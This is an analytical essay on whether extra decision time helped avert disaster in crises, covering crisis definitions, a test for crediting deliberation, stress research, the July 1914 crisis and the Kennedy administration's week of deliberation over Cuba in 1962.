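# Decision time in nuclear and financial crises: whether it prevented disasters, and what that means for AI

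## What is decision time, and when does it deserve credit for avoiding disaster?

Decision time is the time decision-makers have between learning of a threat and the last moment they can choose a response. In a nuclear crisis, heads of government and their advisers make the choice, and the threat may be an enemy's missiles. In a financial crisis, finance ministers, central bankers and regulators decide, and the threat is often a run, in which depositors or lenders rush to withdraw money before others do. Decision time has ranged from minutes to weeks.

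A common explanation of why the worst crises ended without catastrophe is that leaders had time to think. On this account, a president or treasury secretary first leaned towards something rash, spent days hearing objections and then chose something safer. If that is right, time protects against disaster, and anything that shortens it, including artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up attacks or markets, reduces that protection. If it is wrong, the crises ended safely because of luck, an opponent's restraint or a preference the leaders already had in the first hour. More time might then do little, and could even do harm, because forces stay on alert and lenders keep withdrawing money while the leaders think.

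### Four kinds of time

Suppose a couple wake at eight on a Saturday to find water coming through the kitchen ceiling. The only plumber who works weekends stops taking calls at noon. Noon is a deadline, meaning a fixed moment after which an option disappears or a loss becomes final. The couple's decision time is the four hours from eight until noon.

They spend forty minutes tracing the leak, ringing a neighbour who once had the same problem, and arguing about whether to cut the ceiling open. Those forty minutes are deliberation, the part of decision time spent gathering information, comparing options and hearing objections. They spend the rest of the morning eating breakfast and looking for the torch. Meanwhile, water is dripping close to the fuse box and could start a fire whatever the couple decide. Exposure time is the period in which an accident (or, in finance, a panic) could cause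 disaster regardless of anyone's choice. Here it began before the couple woke, and if they ring the plumber at eleven and he comes at two, it lasts until two.

More decision time would help this couple only if they used it to find something out. If the plumber answered calls until six, they might just call later and let the dripping go on longer. They could also turn off the water at the mains, which would shorten their exposure without changing the noon deadline. Leaders in a crisis can sometimes do something similar, such as standing forces down or guaranteeing deposits.

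### How scholars define a crisis

Political scientists include short decision time in the definition of a crisis. Charles Hermann's 1969 *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before it changes, and takes them by surprise. Hermann treated each trait as a scale and combined the three scales into a cube whose eight corners represent eight kinds of situation, with crisis at the corner of high threat, short time and surprise. He expected that in a crisis a few senior officials would decide with little information, rely on loose analogies with the past, and tend to overreact or underreact.

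The neighbouring corners are more useful here because they show what Hermann thought would happen if only one trait changed. If the threat and surprise remained but governments had more time, he expected them to search widely for ideas. His examples include the American planning of 1947 that led to the Marshall Plan, and the Suez crisis. After Egypt nationalised the canal in July 1956, Britain and France spent three months exploring a users' conference and a United Nations resolution while also preparing the attack they launched on 31 October. So even in one of Hermann's own examples, long decision time led to more search but not to restraint.

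If the threat is high and time is short but leaders saw the situation coming, Hermann expected them to carry out an existing plan with minor changes, and to act faster than they would in a crisis. In such a case, most of the thinking happens before decision time begins. That earlier thinking is preparation, and a government can do plenty of it even if it later has very little time to decide. Hermann offered all of this as hypotheses for others to test.

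The largest effort to collect the evidence is the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which began in 1975 and now lists 512 crises between 1918 and 2021. Its founders, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), say in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* that a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest-level decision makers perceive a threat to basic values, finite time for response, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities.

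That list no longer includes surprise, which Hermann himself had dropped by 1980, as *Crises in World Politics* (1982) notes. It also replaces "short" time with "finite" time, which is a looser condition. For example, Bulgaria decreed the deportation of its Turks within three months in 1950, and *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) counts Turkey as having perceived finite time. For the ICB project, time can run out slowly as long as leaders know it will run out.

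Iakhnis and James class that episode as a "near crisis", meaning that leaders perceived a threat and finite time to respond, but no heightened chance of fighting. A near miss, by contrast, is an episode that ended without disaster but could plausibly have ended in one. Many near misses were full crises by the ICB definition. Financial near misses fall outside that definition because the ICB project covers only military-security crises. Hermann's definition can include them, because a bank run can threaten vital goals, leave little time and come as a surprise without anybody expecting a war.

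Both definitions concern how much time leaders believe they have, which may differ from how much they actually have. Hermann compared the American decision to send ground troops to Korea in 1950, which took from a Sunday evening to early Friday morning, with the decision on Cuba in 1962, which took about a week. Some evidence suggested to him that the difference felt even larger to the participants, because the Korean decision seemed more hurried to them than its dates imply. Such beliefs can shorten deliberation, since a government that thinks it has only an hour will deliberate for an hour at most, even if it has longer.

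### The credit test

Showing that leaders had time, and that no disaster followed, is not enough to show that the first caused the second. Decision time deserves credit for avoiding a disaster when five conditions hold:

1. Leaders had more time than the minimum they needed to act.
2. The option they favoured early was more dangerous than the one they chose.
3. Something that time supplied caused the change.
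4. The early option would probably have led to disaster.
5. The gain exceeded the danger that waiting added.

Dates and timestamps are usually enough to check the first condition. Checking the second requires a record of what leaders wanted at the start. The second condition rules out cases in which leaders preferred the cautious course all along, even if they took a week to announce it.

The third requires that the extra time supplied something identifiable, such as a new photograph, an adviser's objection, a letter from the other side, or perhaps just a chance for a temper to cool. If everyone had already read the decisive report in the first hour, the later days get no credit for it.

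The fourth condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody took the early option. Its result would have depended on how an opponent or frightened lenders reacted. In nuclear cases, the best evidence of how the opponent would have reacted is in its archives, which may open decades later or never. Time may still have been useful in a case that doesn't meet this condition, because the early option may have been harmful or foolish without being disastrous.

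The fifth condition is easy to forget, and a little arithmetic shows why it matters. Call the probability of disaster under the early option *e*, the probability under the option finally chosen *c*, and the probability that the extra waiting itself brings disaster *w*. Leaders who wait must first get through the wait and then face the risk of what they chose, so waiting pays only if

*w* + (1 − *w*) × *c* < *e*.

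Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early option carries a 60% risk of disaster, the better option carries 20%, and each day of waiting adds a 5% chance of a fatal accident. After five days, the accumulated risk from waiting is about 23% and the total risk is 38%, well below the 60% from acting early. After fourteen days, the risk from waiting is 51% and the total is 61%, so leaders who wait that long for the better option face slightly more risk than if they had taken the early one. Nobody can measure these three quantities in a real crisis, but anyone who credits the extra days with avoiding disaster is making a rough guess at all of them, even if only implicitly.

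The same test applies to the couple with the leak. Suppose one of them wanted to start sawing at ten past eight, and at half past the neighbour mentioned on the phone the electric cable above the ceiling. The first three conditions hold. The fourth depends on whether the saw would have hit the cable, and the fifth on how likely a fire was in those twenty minutes.

### Survivors and their memoirs

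People mostly tell each other about cases that somebody survived. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, defines survivorship bias as the result of treating survivors of an event as typical of the larger group. In his example, a man named David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. David learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he looked for people who had lived to a hundred. He would have learned a good deal if he had picked ten young people at random and watched them all reach that age.

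A book of crises in which leaders deliberated and the world survived is like David's first group. It leaves out any crisis in which leaders deliberated just as carefully and disaster came anyway. Iakhnis and James similarly question how research on war can test a theory of escalation using only cases that have already escalated.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) go further in *Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that leave no observers, because nobody is around afterwards to record them. Thomas disputes this. He grants that the records of surviving worlds tend to show fewer dangerous events than the true rate would produce. But survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and in his model the two effects cancel, so the frequency observed over a long enough record is a fair guide to the true rate.

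Thomas seems right that survival counts as evidence, but the short nuclear record limits how strong that evidence is. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without getting hurt and declares the hobby safe. Those months are some evidence of safety, but far too little to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking the hobby dangerous. By the same reasoning, Dynomight would lower the estimated yearly risk of nuclear war only modestly after 62 years without one.

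That dispute is about how large the danger was. The credit test is about why nothing happened, and survival is much weaker evidence on that question. Suppose the chance of surviving a given crisis is 95% if deliberation protects people and 80% if they depend on luck. (These numbers are also invented.) One survival then shifts the odds towards deliberation by a factor of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Five survivals in a row shift them by about 2.4, which would not convince a sceptic. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the details of each decision and from comparisons with cases that ended badly. Such comparisons are easier in finance, because banks fail fairly often and the failures can be investigated, whereas no nuclear crisis has yet ended in nuclear war.

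Much of the detail comes from participants, who have reasons to praise their own deliberation. Hermann recommended using memoirs and public statements to learn how leaders perceived a crisis when interviews were impossible, and often there are few other sources. But a former official whose crisis ended well benefits from saying that the first impulse was reckless, the danger was extreme and patient discussion prevented disaster. This makes the second, third and fourth conditions look stronger than they were. An official whose crisis ended badly has an incentive to say that there was no time. Comparing the two kinds of memoir will therefore make time appear to separate success from failure, even if it made no difference.

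Participants can be sincere and still get this wrong. A paper from Chatham House, the London research institute, points out that nuclear decision makers have few chances to learn from misjudging how confident they should be, and that people who feel powerful tend to trust their intuition more. Leaders see the same result, no war, whether they judged well or were lucky. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is a source of danger, and wants scholars to treat luck as a serious subject.

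Recordings and papers made during a crisis are better evidence than recollections, and an opponent's files can be even better for judging what the early option would have led to. New material can change the conclusion. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that recent histories tend to describe the crisis less as an American victory and more as "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe".

### The clocks

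The lengths below are approximate, and they measure different things, so the middle column matters as much as the last.

| Case | What the clock measures | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US "flash crash", May 2010 | Automatic pause in futures trading | 5 seconds |
| Nuclear false alarms, 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Decision time | Minutes |
| US stock market circuit breakers, March 2020 | Each automatic halt in trading | 15 minutes |
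| Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | Decision time before markets reopened | One weekend |
| Able Archer 83, November 1983 | Exposure time during the NATO exercise | 5 days |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Time taken to choose and announce the American response | 6 days |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Exposure time, by the usual dates of 16 to 28 October | 13 days |
| US financial rescue law, September to October 2008 | Time from proposal to signature | 2 weeks |

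## What do studies of many crises say about time pressure?

Time pressure depends on how much leaders have to do as well as how much time they have. *Time Pressure and War Initiation* (Paul, 1995) cites a measure from the political scientist John Oneal, the ratio of the time available to the time needed to carry out the preferred course of action. The smaller the ratio, the more severe the crisis. For example, leaders with a week to move an army are under more time pressure than leaders with an hour to make a telephone call.

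Researchers have studied time pressure in laboratories, diplomatic archives and collections of case studies, and they mostly agree that severe time pressure makes people worse at deciding. It is much less clear that time pressure has caused wars, or that more time would have prevented them.

### How haste could spoil a decision

The Stanford political scientist Alexander George reviewed the research in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986), written for a volume on the medical implications of nuclear war. He treats all three traits in Hermann's definition of a crisis (threat, short time and surprise) as causes of stress, and adds the fatigue that builds up during a long confrontation as a fourth. So a longer crisis may reduce time pressure but increase fatigue.

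George uses "stress" to mean the anxiety or fear that people feel when they see a severe threat to something they value. It affects their choices through the way they cope with it. Under acute stress, people notice fewer options, and the ones they still notice aren't necessarily the best. They fall back on solutions that worked before, whether or not those suit the new situation. They think less about side effects and the longer term. They also tend to believe that they have hardly any choices left, but that their opponent could easily prevent the disaster. If both sides believe this, each will wait for the other to give way.

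Stressed people may also leave much of their decision time unused. George describes a habit called bolstering, in which a leader talks up one option and runs down the others to end the discomfort of choosing. The leader may then decide well before the deadline and miss information that arrives later. The psychologist Irving Janis described a more frantic pattern, hypervigilance, in which someone switches rapidly between options and picks whichever seems likely to bring immediate relief. Someone in that state might not deliberate any more if given an extra week.

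On the other hand, time can let people recover from a bad start. When President Truman heard in 1950 that China had entered the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the crisis. George argues that a sudden crisis may not allow time for this kind of recovery.

Stress can also help. George reports a general finding that performance follows an inverted U, improving as stress rises from low to moderate and worsening as it becomes severe. A worried official may read incoming cables more carefully, but may not take them in at all if worry turns to terror. The level of stress at which performance peaks varies with the person, the task, the occasion and the group.

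This makes the curve hard to use. One can explain any good decision by saying the stress was moderate, and any bad one by saying it was too high. Ruling out either explanation would require a separate measure of stress, which historians rarely have.

George also repeats a caution about laboratory studies of stress that he and the political scientist Ole Holsti published in 1975. The subjects were usually students. Few of the studies gave them problems as complicated as those policymakers face, and many had them work alone, without the colleagues and staff a president has. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Experienced leaders may handle pressure better than students do, but they also face more of it, because a wrong decision could kill millions of people.

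### What the US defence review concluded

In 1974 and 1975 the US Defense Department's research agency funded a review to identify the reliable findings. In *Crisis Management*, Shapiro and Gilbert (1975) condensed more than 100 psychological and sociological studies into 81 propositions, then picked out 15 areas where they thought the evidence was strong enough to guide policy.

Time pressure was among the most important of these. The more time pressure people perceive, the fewer alternatives they consider, and the more likely they are to decide before they have to and to choose wrongly. The pressure can increase when people have less time for one decision or more decisions to make in the same time. Shapiro and Gilbert also report that people in a crisis feel time passing faster than it is.

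The reviewers set a fairly low standard for calling a finding well supported. It needed support from at least two studies with sound methods, and it had to have been studied in real decision-making or seem "intuitively applicable" to real situations. A laboratory result could therefore pass because the reviewers thought it would apply outside the laboratory. So there is good evidence that time pressure hurts performance on experimental tasks, but weaker evidence about how it affects heads of government.

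Shapiro and Gilbert concluded that anything that gives decision-makers more time is beneficial, but their own findings don't support so strong a claim. They report that people become more willing to choose risky options the longer they take part in a decision task, whether things are going well or badly, and they expect less risk-taking in a short crisis. They also report that conflict inside an organisation grows as a crisis lengthens, though disagreement about the task, rather than about personalities, tends to produce better options. Laboratory tasks also have no exposure time, meaning time in which a missile could go off by accident while people are deciding.

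Some of their other findings are about how to use a fixed amount of time better. Groups that already work together do better than groups put together for the occasion. When members disagree, established groups tend to propose new options, while improvised groups tend to water down the existing ones until everybody can accept them. At the start of a complex problem, groups whose members can talk freely also do better than groups that communicate in writing through a chain of command, although the groups that write catch up later. A government could act on these findings before a crisis starts.

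### July 1914

An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and a week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war. These governments later published large collections of their diplomatic documents, which gave researchers an unusually full record of a crisis that ended in disaster.

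Holsti (1965) used those documents in *The 1914 Case* to test how stress affects leaders. Two hypotheses were that, as stress rises, leaders treat time as more important in their decisions and become more concerned with the immediate future than the distant one. Holsti also looked at how leaders saw their own options compared with those of their allies and adversaries, and at the flow of messages between them.

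Holsti used content analysis, which means classifying the statements in a set of texts and counting them. He divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of documentation, so the early periods cover more days than the late ones. He ranked the periods by an adjusted count of how often leaders treated time as important, then compared the periods up to 28 July with those from 29 July to 4 August. The test statistic, *U*, counts how often a late period ranks below an early one, so it is zero when every late period outranks every early one. Holsti reported agreement between coders of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

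Leaders may have written some of these documents for show, so Holsti looked separately at the most private ones, such as the German Kaiser's notes in the margins of telegrams. He found much the same patterns.

In a later summary of the results, quoted by George, Holsti wrote that the volume of communication grew enormously as stress increased, and that leaders often ignored or rejected information that didn't match their expectations. They thought more about time pressure and shifted their attention to immediate consequences. They saw few and shrinking options for themselves and their allies, but thought their adversaries were fairly free to choose.

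The documents contain vivid examples of this last belief. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote that mediation could begin at once if Germany would only "press the button". The Kaiser thought Britain could calm things down with a serious word to St Petersburg and Paris. He also told Tsar Nicholas that the Tsar could still avert the disaster.

However, the counts show only that stress and concern about time rose together. By the last week of July armies were preparing to move, so leaders had good reason to write about time more often. They might have been describing the danger accurately, and the pressure might not have made their judgement worse.

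### How mobilisation created a deadline

The armies of 1914 needed days or weeks to call up their reservists and carry them to the frontier by train. A government that started late risked facing a fully assembled army while its own was only half assembled, so when one government mobilised, its neighbours had less time to decide. The effect was particularly strong in Berlin, because the German war plan called for defeating France quickly, before Russia was fully ready. Paul quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, as saying, "Every hour of delay makes the situation worse".

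The general staffs had worked out their schedules long before, which left leaders with fewer options. Russia's generals objected to mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone because they had no plan for it. One of them, Dobrorolski, later explained: "Once the moment is chosen, everything is settled; there is no going back". When the Kaiser asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, Moltke told him it was impossible because nobody could improvise an army of a million men.

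Some officials in 1914 also created part of the time pressure themselves, by trying to stop their rulers from reconsidering. The Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, helped browbeat the Tsar into ordering general mobilisation, then told the general in charge to smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. In Vienna, the chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, ordered mobilisation a day ahead of schedule, which Holsti interprets as a way to guard against the emperor changing his mind.

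The time pressure in 1914 was also partly imagined. Holsti notes that no country could launch a sudden attack that would cripple an enemy's ability to retaliate, yet in the final week leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do this and intended to. He concludes that the ability to delay a response may be necessary for restraint but isn't enough. Leaders also have to think that waiting is better for them than acting now, and that the other side thinks so too.

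If decision time began with the assassination, the leaders of 1914 had about a month, far longer than President Kennedy had over Cuba, and the result was a world war. But a month may overstate the time they had, because many of them didn't recognise the threat until the end. Arthur Nicolson, a senior British official, doubted that Austria would do anything serious and expected the crisis to pass. On 28 July the Kaiser still thought that every reason for war had gone. If decision time began only when leaders saw the danger, those in London and Berlin had only a few days, and recognising it earlier might have helped. That argument is weaker for leaders who had been considering a war for years.

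### Leaders with years to think

Paul distinguishes the pressure leaders feel at the height of a crisis from a slower kind, which he calls intermediate time pressure. Leaders feel this when they believe they have a limited time, up to about three years, to use a military advantage before it disappears, and they may feel it before any crisis has begun.

Germany before 1914 is one of his examples. Its leaders expected new railways to give Russia easy access to central Europe by 1916, and Russian military power to grow 40% by 1917. At a meeting in December 1912, Moltke argued that war was inevitable and that "the sooner" it came the better. Japan's navy chief, Nagano, argued in July 1941 that Japan had some chance of defeating the United States but that the chance would shrink over time. Pakistan's leaders in 1965 and Egypt's in 1973 also thought they had a temporary advantage. All these governments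 had months or years to deliberate before they chose to fight.

Most of Paul's cases are wars, so they can't show how often leaders saw that they were losing an advantage and still didn't attack. He does mention some occasions when the same governments held back. Japan didn't attack Russia in 1895 or 1902, although it did in 1904, and Egypt put off a war it had planned for 1971. But leaders in both countries held back largely because they thought their forces or weapons weren't yet good enough, so improved forces might be enough to explain the later attacks.

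The sociologist Theodore Abel had gone further in 1941, claiming that in every case leaders decided to fight long before the fighting started, after carefully weighing their chances. Holsti cites this as a direct challenge to his own hypotheses. If Abel was right, the frantic last days of a crisis matter much less than they appear to, and extra time at that stage would seldom change the result. July 1914 gives some support to both views, since Moltke had wanted a war for years, while the Kaiser tried to change the plan at the last moment.

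### Evidence that leaders cope

Decision-making under pressure looks better in case studies of real governments than in laboratory experiments. According to four early books from Michael Brecher's ICB project, which George cites, decision-making often improved in important respects during a crisis or stayed acceptable. Organisations can also become less rigid, and officials often search more widely for information, unless time is too short.

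These studies also had no direct measure of how much stress each leader felt, which made it hard to separate moderate stress from acute stress. Leaders who performed well may have been under only moderate stress, near the top of the inverted U.

Brecher (2018), in *General Findings*, returned to the subject with in-depth studies of 29 foreign policy crises from the century after 1918. He presents them as new evidence against the conventional wisdom about how leaders cope, and considers hypotheses about the effects of both time and stress. His main explanation, which he calls commonality, is that decision-makers in different states respond to high stress in widely shared ways. This challenges a broad view about stress, and doesn't by itself refute the narrower finding that people with less time consider fewer options. But if leaders cope in similar ways in crises that end differently, their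 coping can't explain the different endings.

George also lists leaders who coped badly. The British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to physical and emotional collapse after the Suez invasion failed in 1956. Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt were incapacitated after military defeats in 1962 and 1967. These men had already made their main decisions, so we can learn little from their breakdowns about how haste affects a choice. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's army chief, was unable to continue for a time during the prolonged crisis before the war of June 1967. The long wait may have contributed, though George mentions nicotine poisoning as another possible cause.

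*Crisis, escalation, war* (Holsti, 1972) examined the 1914 crisis and the Cuban Missile Crisis, only the first of which ended in war. According to Paul, Holsti found strong evidence that time pressure becomes more prominent as a crisis intensifies, and called it probably the "most pernicious attribute of a crisis". But if leaders also felt such pressure in October 1962, then feeling pressed for time isn't enough to cause a war.

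Leaders' perceptions of the other side may have mattered more. *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) reports a content analysis of British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents from 1914. The writers exaggerated the language of power when reporting the other side's statements and toned it down when reporting their own side's. This gap widened as the crisis went on, which increased the sense of threat. Winter contrasts this pattern with US and Soviet newspapers from the Cuban crisis. Two crises can't settle which difference was decisive, but the contrast suggests that extra time would help leaders more if they used it to correct their picture of the opponent.

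### Why quick responses and violence may go together

The International Crisis Behavior Project also has a larger sample of 1,131 cases, each covering one state's involvement in a crisis. Researchers could sort these cases by how long each government took to respond, then check whether slower responses were associated with less violence.

Even if crises with more time for decisions were less violent, that wouldn't show that waiting prevents violence, because crises begin in different ways. Some begin with a threatening statement or a trade embargo, and others with a direct military attack. Governments under attack usually have to respond quickly and are also more likely to end up in a war. Greater danger could therefore cause both the faster decisions and the violence.

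An invented example shows how misleading this can be. In it, 100 crises begin with an attack and 100 with a diplomatic threat. War follows 70% of the attacks and 10% of the threats, however quickly the government responds.

| How the crisis began | Quick responses | Wars after quick responses | Slow responses | Wars after slow responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Diplomatic threat | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
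| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 22 |

War follows 58% of the quick responses and 22% of the slow ones. Slowing down prevents no wars in this example, but someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it prevents more than half of wars.

Comparing only crises that began in the same way would remove that error but leave others. For example, an aggressive president might both respond faster and use more force. Keller, Yang and James (2022), in *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, added information about presidents and their advisers to the American cases in the ICB data. After allowing for differences such as the balance of power, they found that leaders' traits, the structure of their advisory groups and the political context all shaped how severe American violence was and how central it was to the response. Anyone measuring the effect of speed would need to allow for these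 factors too.

The delay before a response is also a poor measure of decision time. A government with a month to decide may reply on the first day, perhaps because its leader is exaggerating the merits of a favourite option. Another may wait three months while it prepares an attack, as Britain and France did over Suez. Neither delay shows how much time the leaders had or how much of it they spent deliberating.

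Laboratory studies, even those with students as subjects, can avoid most of these problems by assigning deadlines at random. The people with an hour then face the same danger, on average, as the people with a day. A better test for crisis policy would give experienced officials the same simulated crisis with different deadlines. The simulation would also have to allow for accidents while they deliberated, because otherwise the group with more time would get the benefits of delay without the dangers.

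## Did six days of deliberation change the American choice over Cuba in 1962?

President John F. Kennedy and his brother Robert both thought they knew what the United States would have chosen with less time, but this can't be tested. The president learned on the morning of Tuesday 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. On the evening of Monday 22 October he announced a naval blockade on television. In between, about fifteen advisers argued in secret about whether to bomb the missile sites, invade the island or blockade it. The president later named this group the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm.

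In an interview with three reporters on 17 December 1962, President Kennedy doubted that ExComm would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if it had needed to act on Wednesday, in the first 24 hours (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). His brother Robert, the attorney general, wrote in *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that a decision in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". In The Harvard Crimson's *Crists Tapes*, the Harvard professor Richard Neustadt remembered Robert Kennedy talking about a decision made in three hours rather than 24.

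Historians can check these claims because the president secretly taped many of the White House meetings. Some of the transcripts are in *The Presidential Recordings John F. Kennedy The Great Crises, Volume Two*, edited by Naftali and Zelikow (2001). The tapes don't cover the long meetings at the State Department, so historians rely on notes and recollections for those. According to *Kennedy diary recording of Cuban Missile Crisis*, the president also recorded his memories of a meeting with nine advisers on 18 October.

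### Tuesday 16 October

A U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile sites two days before the first meeting. In the JFK Library's transcript of that meeting, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the United States could either strike quickly or build up pressure while warning its allies and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon preferred the quick strike, because he thought a public build-up would push the Soviets into promising to retaliate. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a surprise strike followed by a blockade to keep out more missiles.

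Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire. He also wanted it to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores, and thought it might kill two or three thousand Cubans. When Kennedy asked how effective a strike would be, someone (probably Taylor) told him it would never be 100%. Towards the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning a strike on the missiles alone. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, had to ask whether Kennedy had ruled out a political approach.

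The participants expressed more doubt that evening. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, shows McNamara setting out three courses: diplomacy, a blockade with open surveillance, and military attack. He said the blockade had "some major defects", but he also complained that nobody had thought through the consequences of attacking, and asked what kind of world they would live in afterwards. *October 1962*, a list of official documents from the Office of the Historian, includes a paper from the same day by Kennedy's special counsel, Theodore Sorensen. It set out questions the government should be ready to answer if it started an attack that might lead to nuclear war.

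Kennedy still wanted forces ready to strike that weekend, though he added that he wasn't saying they should do it. On the first evening, the option he liked best was to bomb only the missiles. He resisted the larger attack that the Joint Chiefs recommended because he thought every step up made a wider war more likely. The Chiefs would rather have done nothing than bomb only the missiles, since that would leave Cuban aircraft free to hit back.

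McNamara's timetable that evening also complicates the claim about 24 hours, because both brothers were imagining a shorter deadline than the one they faced. McNamara had said in the morning that a strike could begin within hours if it was absolutely essential, but the earliest planned strike on the missiles was Saturday 20 October. Analysts first had to interpret new photographs and prepare targets for the pilots. If Kennedy had decided on Wednesday to strike, he would probably have had until Friday to change his mind.

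### How the blockade won

On Wednesday Kennedy met the West German foreign minister and flew to Connecticut to campaign, so that the press would not suspect a crisis. McNamara had become the strongest advocate of a blockade. As Robert Kennedy recalled the argument, a blockade was limited pressure that the United States could increase later, and it left Washington in control of events. Opponents replied that it would do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. New photographs showed at least 16 and possibly 32 missiles, and military experts thought these could be ready within a week.

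George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* cites Sorensen's recollection that a strike on the missile sites alone appealed to almost everyone at first, including the president on Tuesday and Wednesday. That fits what Kennedy said on the first tape. If he had had to act on Wednesday, a limited strike would have been his most likely choice.

On Thursday morning the president spent 38 minutes discussing the federal budget with his cabinet, in a meeting that Naftali and Zelikow also transcribe. That night nine advisers and a driver squeezed into one car to reach the White House, because a line of limousines would have attracted attention. Most of ExComm favoured a blockade by then, but the majority weakened once the president began asking questions. According to Robert Kennedy, some people arrived in favour of an air attack and left in favour of doing nothing.

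President Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs at 9:45 on Friday morning. He told them that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviets would probably seize West Berlin, a Western outpost inside East Germany, and he would have no answer except nuclear weapons. If he did nothing, he said, the Soviets would use the missiles to put pressure on Berlin later. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force replied that a blockade would "lead right into war" and was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. He expected no Soviet reprisal if Kennedy stood firm over Berlin. Admiral George Anderson warned that a blockade would give the Soviets time to finish the missiles. General Earle Wheeler of the Army thought the least risky course was to combine a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion.

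Kennedy answered that the Soviets couldn't let the United States "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything". The tape was still running after he left, when Wheeler told the other generals that the president seemed to want the blockade. But Naftali and Zelikow think Kennedy left the meeting less sure about the blockade. The Chiefs may have shaken him, and he had probably also heard that Bundy now wanted a surprise air strike. Kennedy asked Bundy to keep that option open while he was away campaigning in Ohio and Illinois.

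ExComm split into two camps at the State Department that day. The table shows six people's positions at the start and end of the week.

| Person | Tuesday 16 October | Friday 19 October |
|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | At least a strike on the missiles | Blockade, but with the air strike still available |
| Robert Kennedy | Worried about deaths from bombing; by evening, asked whether to go to war and get it over with | Action that gave the Soviets a chance to pull back |
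| McNamara | Presented three courses and questioned the consequences of attacking | Blockade |
| Bundy | A small strike on the missiles | Surprise air strike, after favouring no action on Thursday |
| Dillon | Quick strike | Air strike |
| Taylor | Surprise strike on missiles and aircraft, without an invasion for now | Air strike |

Dillon and Taylor ended roughly where they had started. Taylor even seems to have become less reluctant to invade, because the newer photographs showed an organised base instead of the few mobile missiles he had expected. Bundy took three positions in four days, so his advice would have depended on which day the president had to decide.

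Rusk suggested dividing into working groups. Each group wrote a full plan, starting with the president's speech, and tried to anticipate what could go wrong. In the afternoon the groups swapped papers, criticised them and handed them back for revision. The blockade group worked out a legal basis, an approach to the Organization of American States (the regional body for the Americas), and procedures for stopping ships.

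Kennedy returned to Washington on Saturday for a formal National Security Council meeting. *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) shows that intelligence officers spent the first twenty minutes presenting photographs. McNamara then argued for the blockade and others for the attack. Kennedy chose the blockade that afternoon, a little over four days after he first heard about the missiles. On Sunday General Walter Sweeney, who would have directed the air strike, told him that even a major surprise attack might not destroy every missile. Robert Kennedy wrote that Sweeney's assessment removed the last of his brother's doubts.

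### What did the extra days add?

Sweeney's warning can't have been new to Kennedy, who had heard much the same thing in the first meeting. Rusk also made the argument about Berlin on Tuesday morning. He compared the situation with the Suez attack of 1956, during which the Soviet Union crushed a revolt in Hungary, and suggested that the Soviets might want to provoke an American attack as cover for a move on Berlin. By Friday, Kennedy was using the same comparison to explain to the Chiefs why he was reluctant to attack. The blockade, the danger of escalation and the likely anger of allies also came up on the first day.

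Most of the arguments that supported the final choice were available within about twelve hours. The later days gave Kennedy time to take them seriously and his staff time to turn the suggestion of a blockade into a plan. This helped less than discovering a decisive fact would have, but it could still have changed the result. A president who has a detailed plan for a strike and only a sentence about a blockade may choose the strike because it is ready.

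The passing days also changed the options. McNamara had said on Tuesday that he would strongly advise against an air strike if a warhead was on site and its launcher could fire it. On Friday analysts reported that two sites were already operational, though McNamara doubted it. If they were right, waiting had made a strike more dangerous and the blockade more attractive by comparison. Kennedy could have moved towards the blockade partly for that reason, even if nobody's argument had persuaded him.

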